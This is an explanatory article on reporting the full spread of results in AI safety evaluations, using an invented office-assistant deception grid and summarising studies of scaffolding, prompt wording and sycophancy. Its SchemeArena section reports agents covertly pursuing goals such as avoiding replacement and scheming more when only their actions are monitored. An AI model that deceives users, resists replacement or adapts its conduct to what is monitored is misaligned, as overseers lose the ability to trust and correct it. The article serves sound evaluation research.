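# Reporting the full range of results in AI safety evaluations: grids, plots, software, data release and cost

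## What an outcome distribution is and what a single rate leaves out

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves, or could behave, in dangerous ways. The evaluator puts the model in a situation over many runs, grades what it does, and usually reduces the results to one number, such as the share of runs in which the model lied to its user. To get that number, the evaluator had to decide how to word the instructions, which tools to give the model and what counts as a lie, among other details. Other evaluators could reasonably have made different choices and got a different number. An outcome distribution is the whole spread of numbers that the reasonable alternatives produce. Reporting it means publishing that spread instead of one value from it.

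### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some evaluations measure capabilities and others measure propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive assignment but still assign work by gender or age. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act, also lists capabilities such as hacking separately from propensities such as a tendency to put capabilities to harmful use.

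*PropensityBench* (2025), a stress test of what models would do with dangerous tools, found that general capability and safety propensity were largely unrelated.

A single number also means different things in capability and propensity tests. If a model solves a problem under one prompt and fails under another, then (luck aside) it can solve the problem, and the evaluator can attribute the failure to a bad prompt. So it makes sense to look for the set-up that gets the most out of the model and report that score. Propensities have no such best set-up. If a model deceives its user under one prompt and behaves honestly under another, both results are facts about the model, and a rate of deception means little without the conditions that produced it.

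Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that propensity tests often reduce behaviour to one summary statistic, which then depends on the mix of situations in the test. They propose a statistical model that gives each test item a band on a scale, such as risk aversion, within which a system should do well on that item. They use a band because both reckless and timid systems can choose badly. They then estimate a system's position on the scale from many such items. Reporting an outcome distribution is a more modest remedy that keeps the individual results separate and needs no underlying scale.

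### The office-agent example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A model works as an office assistant, and an evaluator wants to know how often it deceives its user. For each run, the evaluator records a yes or no for whether the assistant deceived the user. The evaluator finds six design choices that could be made either way.

| Factor | What varies | First option | Second option |
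|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reason to deceive | Absent | Present |
| B | Wording of the system prompt | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase |
| C | Tool format | JSON | Plain text |
| D | Context length | Short | Long |
| E | Reasoning budget | Low | High |
| F | The user | Named | Unnamed |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before any request. JSON is a common format for structured data, used here for messages between the assistant and its tools. Context is the material available to the model when it acts, and the reasoning budget limits how much reasoning it can write before acting.

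Each row of the table is a factor, meaning a choice the evaluator could defensibly have made differently, and the alternatives are its options. A configuration, or cell, takes one option from every factor, for example reason present, first paraphrase, JSON, short context, low budget and named user. The grid is the set of all configurations the evaluator counts as admissible. Here every combination is admissible, so the grid has 2⁶ = 64 configurations, but some evaluations will have to exclude combinations. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers across several disciplines, works through a case with 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations and warns that individually defensible options may not be defensible together.

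Models do not give the same output every time, so the evaluator runs each configuration 50 times. Each independent run is a repeat, which *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls a "trial". Every repeat leaves a transcript, the full record of the run with its prompts, model outputs, tool calls and scores. A judge of deception needs the whole transcript because the model's last message alone may not show whether it told the truth. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking assistant whose last message may report a booking, when what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

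Six two-option factors give 64 configurations, and running each one 50 times produces 3,200 transcripts. At an assumed $0.40 per transcript, the full grid costs $1,280, compared with $20 for a single configuration. Each additional two-option factor doubles the cost, so a grid with ten factors would cost $20,480. This is why evaluators often cannot run a full grid.

### Choices made before the run and after it

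All six factors in the table are generation-side choices. They change what the model sees or how it runs, so trying another option takes new model runs. Scoring-side choices cover who grades the saved outputs, how strictly, which outputs to leave out, and how to analyse the rest. The evaluator can change these without running the tested model again.

In the office-agent example, the graders are judge models, which are other AI models that read and assess the transcripts. The evaluator can choose between two judges and between two grading thresholds, a lower and a higher bar for counting a run as deceptive. This gives four scoring rules, all of which apply to the same 3,200 transcripts.

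In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied only the scoring on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model decides which of two models gave the better answer. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed and changed the judge's instructions, using all eight combinations of three two-option choices. Changing only the scoring saves the compute needed to generate new answers, but it can still take many calls to the judge, 17,000 in the main experiment. When Yorke reran the judge with the same default instructions, the overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict of win, tie or loss changed on 21.2% of the prompts. An evaluator who relies on a judge model may therefore need to repeat the grading as well as the runs.

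A specification is one configuration, or one comparison of configurations, combined with one set of scoring-side choices, and it yields one number. The rate *p*(*c*, *s*) is the share of the 50 transcripts from configuration *c* that are classified as deceptive under scoring rule *s*. With 64 configurations and four scoring rules, there are 256 such rates, each from a different specification.

The evaluator may care less about the rate than about factor A: does a reason to deceive make the assistant deceive more? For that, each configuration with the reason present pairs up with the one configuration that has the same options on B to F and the reason absent. The number of interest is then the difference

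*d*(*r*, *s*) = *p*(reason present, *r*, *s*) − *p*(reason absent, *r*, *s*),

where *r* stands for the options on the other five factors. There are 32 pairs and four scoring rules, so 128 specifications of the difference.

The four rates from one configuration come from the same 50 transcripts, so they will tend to agree whatever the truth is. These specifications are therefore not independent, and a joint test of the whole set has to account for that.

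### Two kinds of spread

The outcome distribution is the spread of results over all specifications. The error bar on a single rate usually describes only the spread over repeats of one configuration. Suppose the assistant's true rate of deceiving its user in one configuration is 10%. With 50 repeats, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. Running 5,000 repeats reduces it to about 0.4 points but tells the evaluator nothing about the other 63 configurations.

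Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, formalize this separation. They give each specification its own probability distribution for the quantity of interest and then study how far apart those distributions are. They point out that the simplest summary, the largest result minus the smallest, is not enough because two specifications can give similar estimates with very different uncertainty.

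The range can also mislead because it includes sampling noise. Suppose the true rate were exactly 10% in all 64 configurations. With 50 repeats each, chance alone would typically produce measured rates from about 2% in the lowest configuration to about 20% in the highest. Publishing only those two figures would make a steady model look erratic. An outcome distribution is therefore hard to interpret without the number of repeats behind each point.

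Averaging over the grid still hides how results vary between configurations. A mean deception rate of 5% over 64 configurations could result from the model deceiving in 5% of runs in every configuration, or from it deceiving in 40% of runs in eight configurations and never in the other 56. A company that plans to use the model in one of those eight would want to know which is true.

A single rate can also depend on who picks the set-up. A developer would probably prefer a low rate of deception, and a researcher with a paper to publish may prefer a striking one. Either could search the 64 configurations for a rate they like and defend the set-up behind it, because the grid includes only defensible set-ups. This can happen without dishonesty if they try a few versions and stop at the one that seems to "work".

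### Where the approach comes from

Psychologists had the same trouble with data analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) notes that before running a statistical test, researchers must decide which participants to leave out and how to group the rest, and that several choices are usually reasonable. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on every data set those choices produce. The paper applied this method to published research, based on two studies, which reported that fertility over the menstrual cycle affected women's religiosity and politics, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. For the first study, the processing choices gave 120 consistent versions of the data. The published version had shown a statistically significant effect on religiosity, but only 7 of the 120 did. Researchers were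 checking results under several models before the method had this name, and Short and colleagues cite examples from 1969 and 1985.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015 working paper; 2020 journal article) turned the idea into a three-step procedure. Researchers first list the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. They then display all the results in one graph, along with the decisions behind each. Finally, they test jointly whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect. The procedure was first applied to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure the femininity of a name, produced 1,728 specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates were in the direction originally predicted,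 but only 37 were statistically significant. The terms "specification curve" and "multiverse" overlap considerably. Short and colleagues propose "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term and treat the specification curve as one way to display the results, with more emphasis on the joint test.

### Running the experiment again

Both methods began with existing data. *The Multiverse of Methods* (Harder, 2020) described this as a limitation, because researchers also make decisions during data collection that affect results. It proposed building the multiverse from real studies that had used different methods, and its worked example drew on 19 studies of shooting decisions. Little more is possible with finished experiments on people, but such studies tend to differ in several respects at once, and they won't cover every combination of methods.

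AI evaluators are in a better position, because they can rerun the experiment under each option. If the first runs used JSON, switching the tools to plain text may take a small code change and, at the office-agent example's invented price, $20 per configuration. Evaluators can test every combination of options, so the effect of tool format does not get mixed up with the effect of, say, context length. The model does need to stay the same between batches, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Yorke used a dated, fixed version of the main judge for the October runs for this sort of reason. An earlier comparison of May with August had used an undated name, so the disagreement between those two runs may be partly due to changes in the model.

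Researchers who can change the experiment can also more easily change the question by accident. Saraceno and Calcagnì require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, since otherwise the spread may reflect a change in what the researcher is measuring. Two paraphrases of a system prompt plausibly meet this requirement. Factor A in the office-agent example does not if the quantity is the rate of deception, because how often an assistant deceives when it has a reason to is a different question from how often it deceives when it has none. The 256 rates mix answers to these two questions. Each of the 128 differences measures only how much the reason to deceive adds to the rate, with the other five factors and the scoring rule held fixed.

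## How much measured behaviour depends on the test set-up

In late 2024, public testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same model the same school maths problems, using the same prompting method, and each got a different score. They traced the differences to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how long they let the output run. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a blog post, describes this case and introduces a much larger experiment on whether safety tests give more consistent results.

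### Four ways of running the same model

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran that experiment on six leading models in their February 2026 versions. Developers usually run safety benchmarks by sending the model a bare question. Products often wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, splits up the work or gives it tools. The experiment compared four configurations:

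- Direct: the model gets the question in a single call and answers it.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator and a scratchpad, for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call that contains nothing else, and combines the answers in a last call that contains the original question again.

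The four benchmarks consisted of 800 BBQ questions on social bias, 817 TruthfulQA questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 questions on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and 500 requests, some harmful and some harmless, that test whether a model refuses only the harmful ones. Testing six models in four configurations produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini model. Each model answered each question once per configuration, so the error bars reflect variation between questions but not between repeated runs.

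In the pooled results, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under multi-agent and 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat rates within two points of each other as equivalent. By that standard, only map-reduce differed from direct responses, with a safe rate 7.3 points lower (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The pooled figures depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and roughly 8 on BBQ, but raised the refusal score by 8.4. The changes in refusals were mixed. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful ones instead of 94.4%.

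The near-zero average for multi-agent is misleading too. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that does not contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". Adding the critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but on questions that the passage does answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. This drop would matter a great deal to a company whose assistant answers questions from documents, and the pooled result does not show it.

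The models differed most on sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not side with the user (Gemini is missing because of the version error).

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce | ReAct | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 47.2 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
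| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 41.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Pooled | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 | 34.1 | 36.0 |

Testing only Opus 4.6 would suggest that map-reduce makes models much more sycophantic, while testing only Llama 4 would suggest the opposite. The pooled change of 0.4 points obscures this difference. However, Llama 4 started so low that it had little room to fall, and the five models' scores were closer together under map-reduce than at the start. Map-reduce may therefore partly be weakening whatever tendency each model had, but the experiment can't establish that.

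### Multiple choice against open-ended questions

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tends to drop the answer options. Gringras checked what the model received in a sample of runs. Half of the original questions had answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question calls contained any sign of them, so the model was usually answering multiple-choice questions as if they were open-ended.

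A follow-up on 200 questions put the options back into every sub-question call. This recovered 91% of the map-reduce loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The blog post's earlier conclusion that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding" looks too strong for GPT-5.2 and wrong for Llama 4.

A separate experiment tested the effect of question format. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each version once directly and once through a scaffold that kept the whole question intact, giving 4,400 responses. Two of the five question sets, facts about AI and the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, had no safety content and served as comparisons.

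| Questions | Number | Multiple-choice score (%) | Open-ended score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Format also changed which model was least sycophantic. In multiple-choice form it was GPT-5.2, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In open-ended form it was Opus 4.6, at 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

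It is unclear how much of this comes from the model behaving differently. A program read off the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could produce a gap with no change in behaviour. The blog post argued against this explanation because a lenient judge would have raised scores on the two comparison sets as well. But the set of AI facts has only ten questions, and the confidence interval on its gap runs from −16 to +15 points. A judge can also be lenient about bias but strict about general knowledge. The revised paper acknowledges that these comparisons do not rule out leniency and treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures. Such differences are still a serious problem for an evaluator who has to choose one procedure.

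The BBQ gap fell from 16.2 points in the blog post, which used the study's first numbers from early 2026, to 4.8 points in the October revision. The multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the pooled loss under map-reduce stayed at 7.3 points.

### Does the result survive other analyses?

Gringras also drew a specification curve. The study plan listed 29 analytic choices, and the main curve varied three of them: which benchmarks to include (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but the refusal test), which models to include (all six, all but DeepSeek, or all but Opus 4.6), and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or drop them. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Map-reduce was significantly less safe than direct prompting in all 18, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73 (1 would mean no difference). Multi-agent differed significantly from direct prompting in 15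 of the 18, and ReAct did in 12.

A score of 18 out of 18 is much weaker evidence than 18 replications would be, because all 18 specifications are scoring-side variations on the same set of responses. The only benchmarks that any specification leaves out are the two on which map-reduce did no harm overall, and none leaves out TruthfulQA, where it did the most harm. The curve does show that the result does not depend on Opus 4.6, DeepSeek or the treatment of unreadable answers.

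A wider, exploratory curve varied nine choices over five models and had 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. Map-reduce looked harmful in 249 of those 256, and significantly so in 233 (91.0%). The multi-agent set-up significantly improved safety in 74.2% of specifications on this curve, whereas the main analysis had found a small loss. The finding that map-reduce reduces safety is therefore fairly secure for these models and benchmarks, but it is unclear whether adding a critic helps or harms on average.

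Gringras acknowledges a conflict of interest, because Opus 4.6 did much of the work of building the test software and was also one of the models tested. Without Opus 4.6's results, the loss from map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Rerunning the study with software built by another model would address the conflict better than any reanalysis. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so the study offers no direct evidence about deception or sabotage.

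### Changing the words of the prompt

Scaffolds change many things at once, so to isolate the effect of wording, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in the review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in all six models. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral). On TruthfulQA, forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Here the direction was consistent across models on each benchmark, perhaps because these instructions changed what was asked and not just how it was worded.

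Rewording that is supposed to preserve the meaning has less regular effects. In July 2026 a small team of newcomers to AI evaluation spent five days at the end of a training course trying 26 prompt variations on 14 models, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing. The three tests covered honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. The team expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be steadier, but neither pattern appeared across the three tests. The one consistent result was that presenting a question as hypothetical increased sycophancy, more so in weaker models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

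Because the results changed in different directions, the team needed to know whether the wording had any effect. The average absolute change can't show this alone, because chance also produces changes. In the invented office-agent example, if two paraphrases both had a true deception rate of 10%, their measured rates would differ by about five percentage points on average after 50 runs each.

The team ran the original prompts 20 times each to measure how much the scores varied when nothing had changed, then compared this with how much they varied when the wording changed. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's scores varied more between wordings than between repeats. In the other two tests, most models' scores did too, but less clearly. Wording seems to affect the scores, but in a different way for each model and test.

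The project was far too small to support further conclusions. It used only two or three original prompts per test and ran each variation four times, so a yes-or-no test could only give 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Many models also started near the top or bottom of the scale, where scores had little room to move in one direction.

Some findings do hold up under rewording. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh, 2026) studied models that act as survey respondents, which some social scientists use as a cheap substitute for people. The study varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the randomness of the output and the number of worked examples. This made a grid of 2,592 cells, and the study analysed 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 survey of American voters. The difference between the answers of simulated Democrats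 and Republicans pointed the same way in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and in 83% on the third.

The main source of the remaining variation differed by topic. On gun control, question framing accounted for about 2.5 times as much variance as model choice, while on the other two topics model choice mattered most. An evaluator who had studied only gun control would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which factor to vary in later tests.

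The simulated gaps between the parties were also too large, at 1.71 to 2.17 times the real ones on the questions where the comparison made sense. A result can therefore hold across a whole grid and still be inaccurate, because every specification can share the same error. Crainic and colleagues could detect this error only because real voters had answered the same questions, an outside check that tests of deception usually lack.

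### Changing the situation

The evidence closest to the office-agent example comes from *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a study of scheming. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They had AI models write 400 scenarios, each giving an agent tools, files and a harmless task that it can finish honestly. They then varied whether the instructions also contain a long-term goal such as avoiding replacement, whether failure has consequences for the agent, whether the agent gets hints about how to pursue the goal, and whether anyone is monitoring it. They chose seven combinations of these conditions, while a complete grid would have had up to 36.

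With all four factors off, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added between 2 and 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal brought the rate to between 74% and 81%, depending on the model. Under a light hint, telling the agent that someone was monitoring its actions but not its reasoning *raised* the rate in three models, by about five points each. With at most 400 scenarios per set-up, the sampling error on such a difference is around three points, so no single increase is convincing, though all three were in the same direction. Two other models schemed in nearly every run, with or without monitoring.

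The effect of a long-term goal is too large to be noise, but its meaning is less clear. An agent that pursues the goal is partly following instructions, because the goal is one of them. Adding it changes what the test measures as well as the set-up, just as adding a reason to deceive did in the office-agent example.

The absolute rates are not very reliable. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during a trial run with a goal and a hint, which pushes all the rates up. The threshold for scheming was also low. A judge model looked for several signs of scheming and counted the whole run if it found even suggestive evidence of one covert action. Against human annotators, the judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. This combination is only possible if the check included no run that the judge correctly cleared. The check therefore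 shows that about one in six flagged runs was a false positive, but not how often the judge would flag an honest agent. False positives could account for a good part of the 22% to 32% of runs that counted as scheming with every factor off, though they could hardly explain a rise to 74% or more. The five models were also fairly old by the time the study appeared in September 2026.

### Could an evaluator have guessed?

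To skip most of the grid and correct for the rest, evaluators would need to know in advance which choices matter and in which direction, but such predictions can fail. Gringras wrote down predictions before collecting the data, and by the blog post's count, three of five directional predictions failed. A critic did reduce sycophancy as predicted, by 2.1 points on average. But Gringras expected scaffolds to leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, and map-reduce caused its largest loss there. Gringras also expected safety to decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it stayed flat until map-reduce and then dropped. The role of answer format was a complete surprise.

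Results in these studies often depend on the set-up, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Five predictions are a small sample, but the other studies also support this conclusion. The newcomers' two hypotheses found little support, and few people would have expected monitoring to increase scheming. The harm from map-reduce, the gap between simulated voters and the effect of an explicit goal all persisted under most of the alternatives tried. Evaluators could distinguish these findings from those that changed with the set-up only by running the alternatives.

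## Choosing which settings belong in the grid

Since only a run can show whether an alternative matters, the evaluator has to decide which alternatives deserve one. Leaving out a choice that matters makes a result look steadier than it is. Adding poor options does harm too, because they bury the good ones while the report looks more thorough. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim that the evaluation should support.
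2. List every choice that someone could defensibly have made otherwise.
3. Sort the choices into generation-side and scoring-side.
4. Drop options that change the question.
5. Remove duplicates and impossible combinations.
6. Fix the list before the first run that counts.

The claim that an evaluation is meant to support determines much of what belongs in the grid. The claim should specify the model version, the behaviour, the kind of use it covers and the quantity to report. For example, "the assistant deceives its user in a certain share of office tasks" and "the assistant deceives its user more often when it has a reason to" need different grids, even if both start from the same six factors.

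When listing choices, evaluators most easily miss the default settings in their own software, because they don't remember choosing them. Gringras found two. The first was reading the first answer in each response. Llama 4 often mentions several answers before settling on one, so this method picked up the wrong one. Reading the last answer instead raised the model's accuracy in one test on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. The second was a settings error that capped every response at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the plan had allowed 2,048 for scaffolded runs. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras later excluded, 519 had hit the cap.

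Sorting the choices shows which ones are easy to vary. Evaluators can include more scoring-side options, but each one still multiplies the number of specifications and needs a justification.

### Which options are real alternatives

The first step of Simonsohn and colleagues' procedure amounts to three tests: a specification must be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant.

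In the invented office-agent example, a system prompt that tells the assistant to spare the company embarrassment would fail the first test if it were included as a paraphrase under factor B, because it gives the assistant a reason to deceive. Counting 50 transcripts graded under four scoring rules as 200 independent runs would fail the second test, because the error bars would be too narrow. Reporting the share of honest runs alongside the share of deceptive ones would fail the third, because either share can be calculated from the other.

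Simonsohn and colleagues also tell researchers to leave out clearly inferior options. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, objected that this advice came without enough help in recognising them, and that published multiverse analyses rarely explained why their options were equally good. They sort decisions into three types:

- Type E (equivalent): there is good reason to expect the options to work equally well, so all of them belong in the analysis.
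- Type N (not equivalent): there is good reason to think some options are better, so the researcher should keep those and drop the others.
- Type U (uncertain): nobody knows enough to say, so the researcher can run all the options but should treat the results as exploratory.

Options can fail to be equivalent because one measures the concept less well, estimates a different effect or gives a less precise estimate. One example in the paper is an analysis of adolescents' well-being and technology use. The full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores was signal and the rest noise. A single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14. The analysis still included more than 15,000 measures built from single items or subsets of items.

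Including an inferior option in each of several decisions affects most of the grid. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is better in each decision, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The median then mostly reflects specifications that should not have been run.

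Safety evaluations have the same problem. An early version of Gringras's study detected refusals by keyword scoring, which searches for patterns in the text, while the current version uses a judge model, as originally planned. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Treating it as an equal alternative would widen the range of results for reasons that have little to do with the models. The choice between judge models is less clear. When GPT-5.2 regraded a sample of the refusal responses, its agreement with the original grades was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The choice of judge is therefore a Type U decision, at least until people have graded a sample.

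Del Giudice and Gangestad meant their scheme for the analysis of existing data, so it needs some adjustment for generation-side choices. For example, an assistant may really deceive more in long contexts than in short ones. The two context lengths are then not equivalent, but both belong in the grid if the claim covers both kinds of task. The evaluator should therefore ask whether each generation-side option is a fair instance of what the claim describes, while the main concern for scoring-side choices is whether each option measures the behaviour equally well. In the office-agent example, this might give the following judgements.

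| Choice | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: reason to deceive | Treatment | The claim is about its effect |
| B: system prompt wording | Equivalent, if the meaning is the same | Both versions should give the same instructions |
| C: tool format | Uncertain | Plain text may cause failed tool calls, leaving fewer chances to deceive |
| D: context length | Include both | Office work includes short and long tasks |
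| E: reasoning budget | Include both if customers can choose | Otherwise only the product's own setting fits the claim |
| F: named or unnamed user | Include both | Some users give a name and others don't |
| Judge model | Uncertain | One judge may agree with people more often |
| Grading threshold | Uncertain | The lower bar may count behaviour that the claim does not cover |

A small pilot can help with the uncertain rows. If plain-text tool calls fail in a third of runs, for example, the evaluator can fix the format before the main experiment.

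### Why factor A is the treatment

In the office-agent example, the claim is about the effect of a reason to deceive, so factor A is the treatment. Factors B to F are nuisance choices, which the evaluator varies only to see whether the effect persists.

Averaging over factor A as if it were another nuisance choice gives a number with no clear meaning. Suppose the assistant deceives in 2% of runs without a reason and 14% with one. The average over the whole grid is 8%, which describes neither situation. If the evaluator adds a second kind of reason that also gives 14%, the average rises to 10%, although the assistant hasn't changed and the effect of having a reason is still 12 percentage points.

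An evaluator who also wants to report rates should therefore report them separately for the 128 configurations that contain a reason and the 128 that don't.

The claim determines which factor is the treatment. If the claim were that the assistant deceives unnamed users more often, F would be the treatment, and the evaluator would have to fix A or report its two options separately. Researchers disagree about a similar issue in data analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues argued that adding control variables usually changes the question, so researchers should not normally mix analyses with and without them. But Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that another well-known method was demonstrated by varying only the control variables.

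### How extra options move the average

Even when every option is admissible, the number of similar options affects the summary. Suppose one wording of the system prompt gives a deception rate of 25% and another gives 5%, for a mean of 15%. If the evaluator adds two near-copies of the second wording that also give 5%, the mean falls to 10% and the median falls from 15% to 5%. This can easily happen by accident, such as when someone asks a model for a few more versions of a prompt. The range is still 5% to 25%, but its weakness is that adding options can widen it but never narrow it.

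One remedy is to set weights within each factor. The 25% wording gets a weight of 1/2, and the three similar wordings share the other half, at 1/6 each. The mean is then

(1/2 × 25%) + 3 × (1/6 × 5%) = 15%,

as it was before the copies. In a full grid, the weight of a configuration is the product of the weights of its options. If the weights within each factor add up to 1, so do the weights of all the configurations.

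Removing near-copies before running anything is even better. Using four wordings instead of two would double the office-agent grid to 128 configurations and its hypothetical cost to $2,560, with half the money going to near-copies.

Equal weights are also an assumption. Weighting named and unnamed users equally assumes that half of real users give their name. If a company knows that 90% do, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would better estimate the rate its customers will see. Evaluators often won't know such figures, so they should also publish the result for each option. A reader who sees 25% for one wording and 5% for the other can apply different weights, and will still see the 25% however many copies the grid contains.

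Evaluators should check that paraphrases mean the same thing. Two people who haven't seen any results could each list what each version of a prompt tells the assistant to do, what it forbids and what goals it mentions. If their lists differ between two versions, the versions are not paraphrases. Evaluators should also identify near-copies by their wording and meaning, without looking at their results. When two clearly different prompts give the same rate, that is evidence that the result is robust, and deleting one as a "duplicate" would discard that evidence.

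When two prompts give results as far apart as 25% and 5%, the evaluator has good reason to reread both. One of them may tell the assistant to keep clients happy, which a dishonest assistant could take as encouragement. If the evaluator then reclassifies that prompt, they should note the change in the report and still include the prompt's result. If they find no difference in meaning, both prompts should stay in the grid despite the gap.

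### What happened to a list of 29 choices

Gringras's specification curve shows how hard it is to get from a long list to a usable grid. The plan listed 29 choices: six about scoring, seven about the statistical model, six about which data to include, five about cleaning up the responses before grading and five about how to run the scaffolds. Of these, 24 had two options, four had three and one had four. Crossing them all would give

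2²⁴ × 3⁴ × 4 = 5,435,817,984

specifications, or about 5.4 billion. Many would be redundant. Four of the clean-up choices presumably have no effect if the judge reads the raw responses, which is the fifth choice. Another choice was whether to cut responses off at about 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 tokens before scoring, but after the error that capped responses at 1,024 tokens, all four options would do practically the same thing.

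The five choices about running the scaffolds were generation-side:

| Choice | Planned options |
|---|---|
| Maximum ReAct rounds | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Revisions after the critic's review | 1 or 2 |
| Map-reduce chunks | 2, 3 or 5 |
| System prompt | Strict or soft |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | 0 or 0.3 |

These options give 72 combinations for each of the four ways of running the model, or 288 in all. Most are duplicates because some settings only affect some of the four ways. For example, the number of ReAct rounds makes no difference to map-reduce. Only 36 combinations are distinct: four for direct prompting, 12 for ReAct, eight for multi-agent and 12 for map-reduce. Running all 36 on six models would have taken more than half a million responses instead of 62,808.

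The main study ran only one version of each scaffold, at a temperature of 0 wherever the model allowed it. On the generation side, the data therefore vary only across four ways of running the model, six models and two context lengths. Context length wasn't on the list of 29, and the main analysis used only short contexts.

At least one of the skipped options can matter a great deal. In a feasibility test, Gringras tried GPT-5.2 in another scaffold, in which the model writes code to work through its input. The scaffold failed to operate in all ten cases with a strict system prompt to give only the letter of the answer, but worked in all ten with a general prompt to be helpful.

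The plan called for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the published main and exploratory curves have only 18 and 384. The paper's log of changes records the reduction without giving a reason. Two of the main curve's three choices, leaving out a whole benchmark and leaving out a model, aren't among the 29 listed choices. The exploratory curve's 384 specifications also can't cover every combination of its nine choices, which would give at least 512.

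An evaluator can reasonably report 384 specifications out of 5.4 billion, because most of the rest would add nothing. But readers need to know how the evaluator chose those 384. It would be enough to include a table with a row for each planned choice, listing the options run, the options dropped and why.

Even this list left out two choices that turned out to matter: whether map-reduce passes the answer options to its sub-questions, and whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Adding more statistical variations would not have revealed either.

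### Using AI agents to propose options

AI agents can cheaply find choices that one person would miss. The evidence so far comes mostly from data analysis, where agents receive a fixed data set and decide how to analyse it. Designing prompts and tools for a safety evaluation is a different task, but many of the same problems seem likely to arise.

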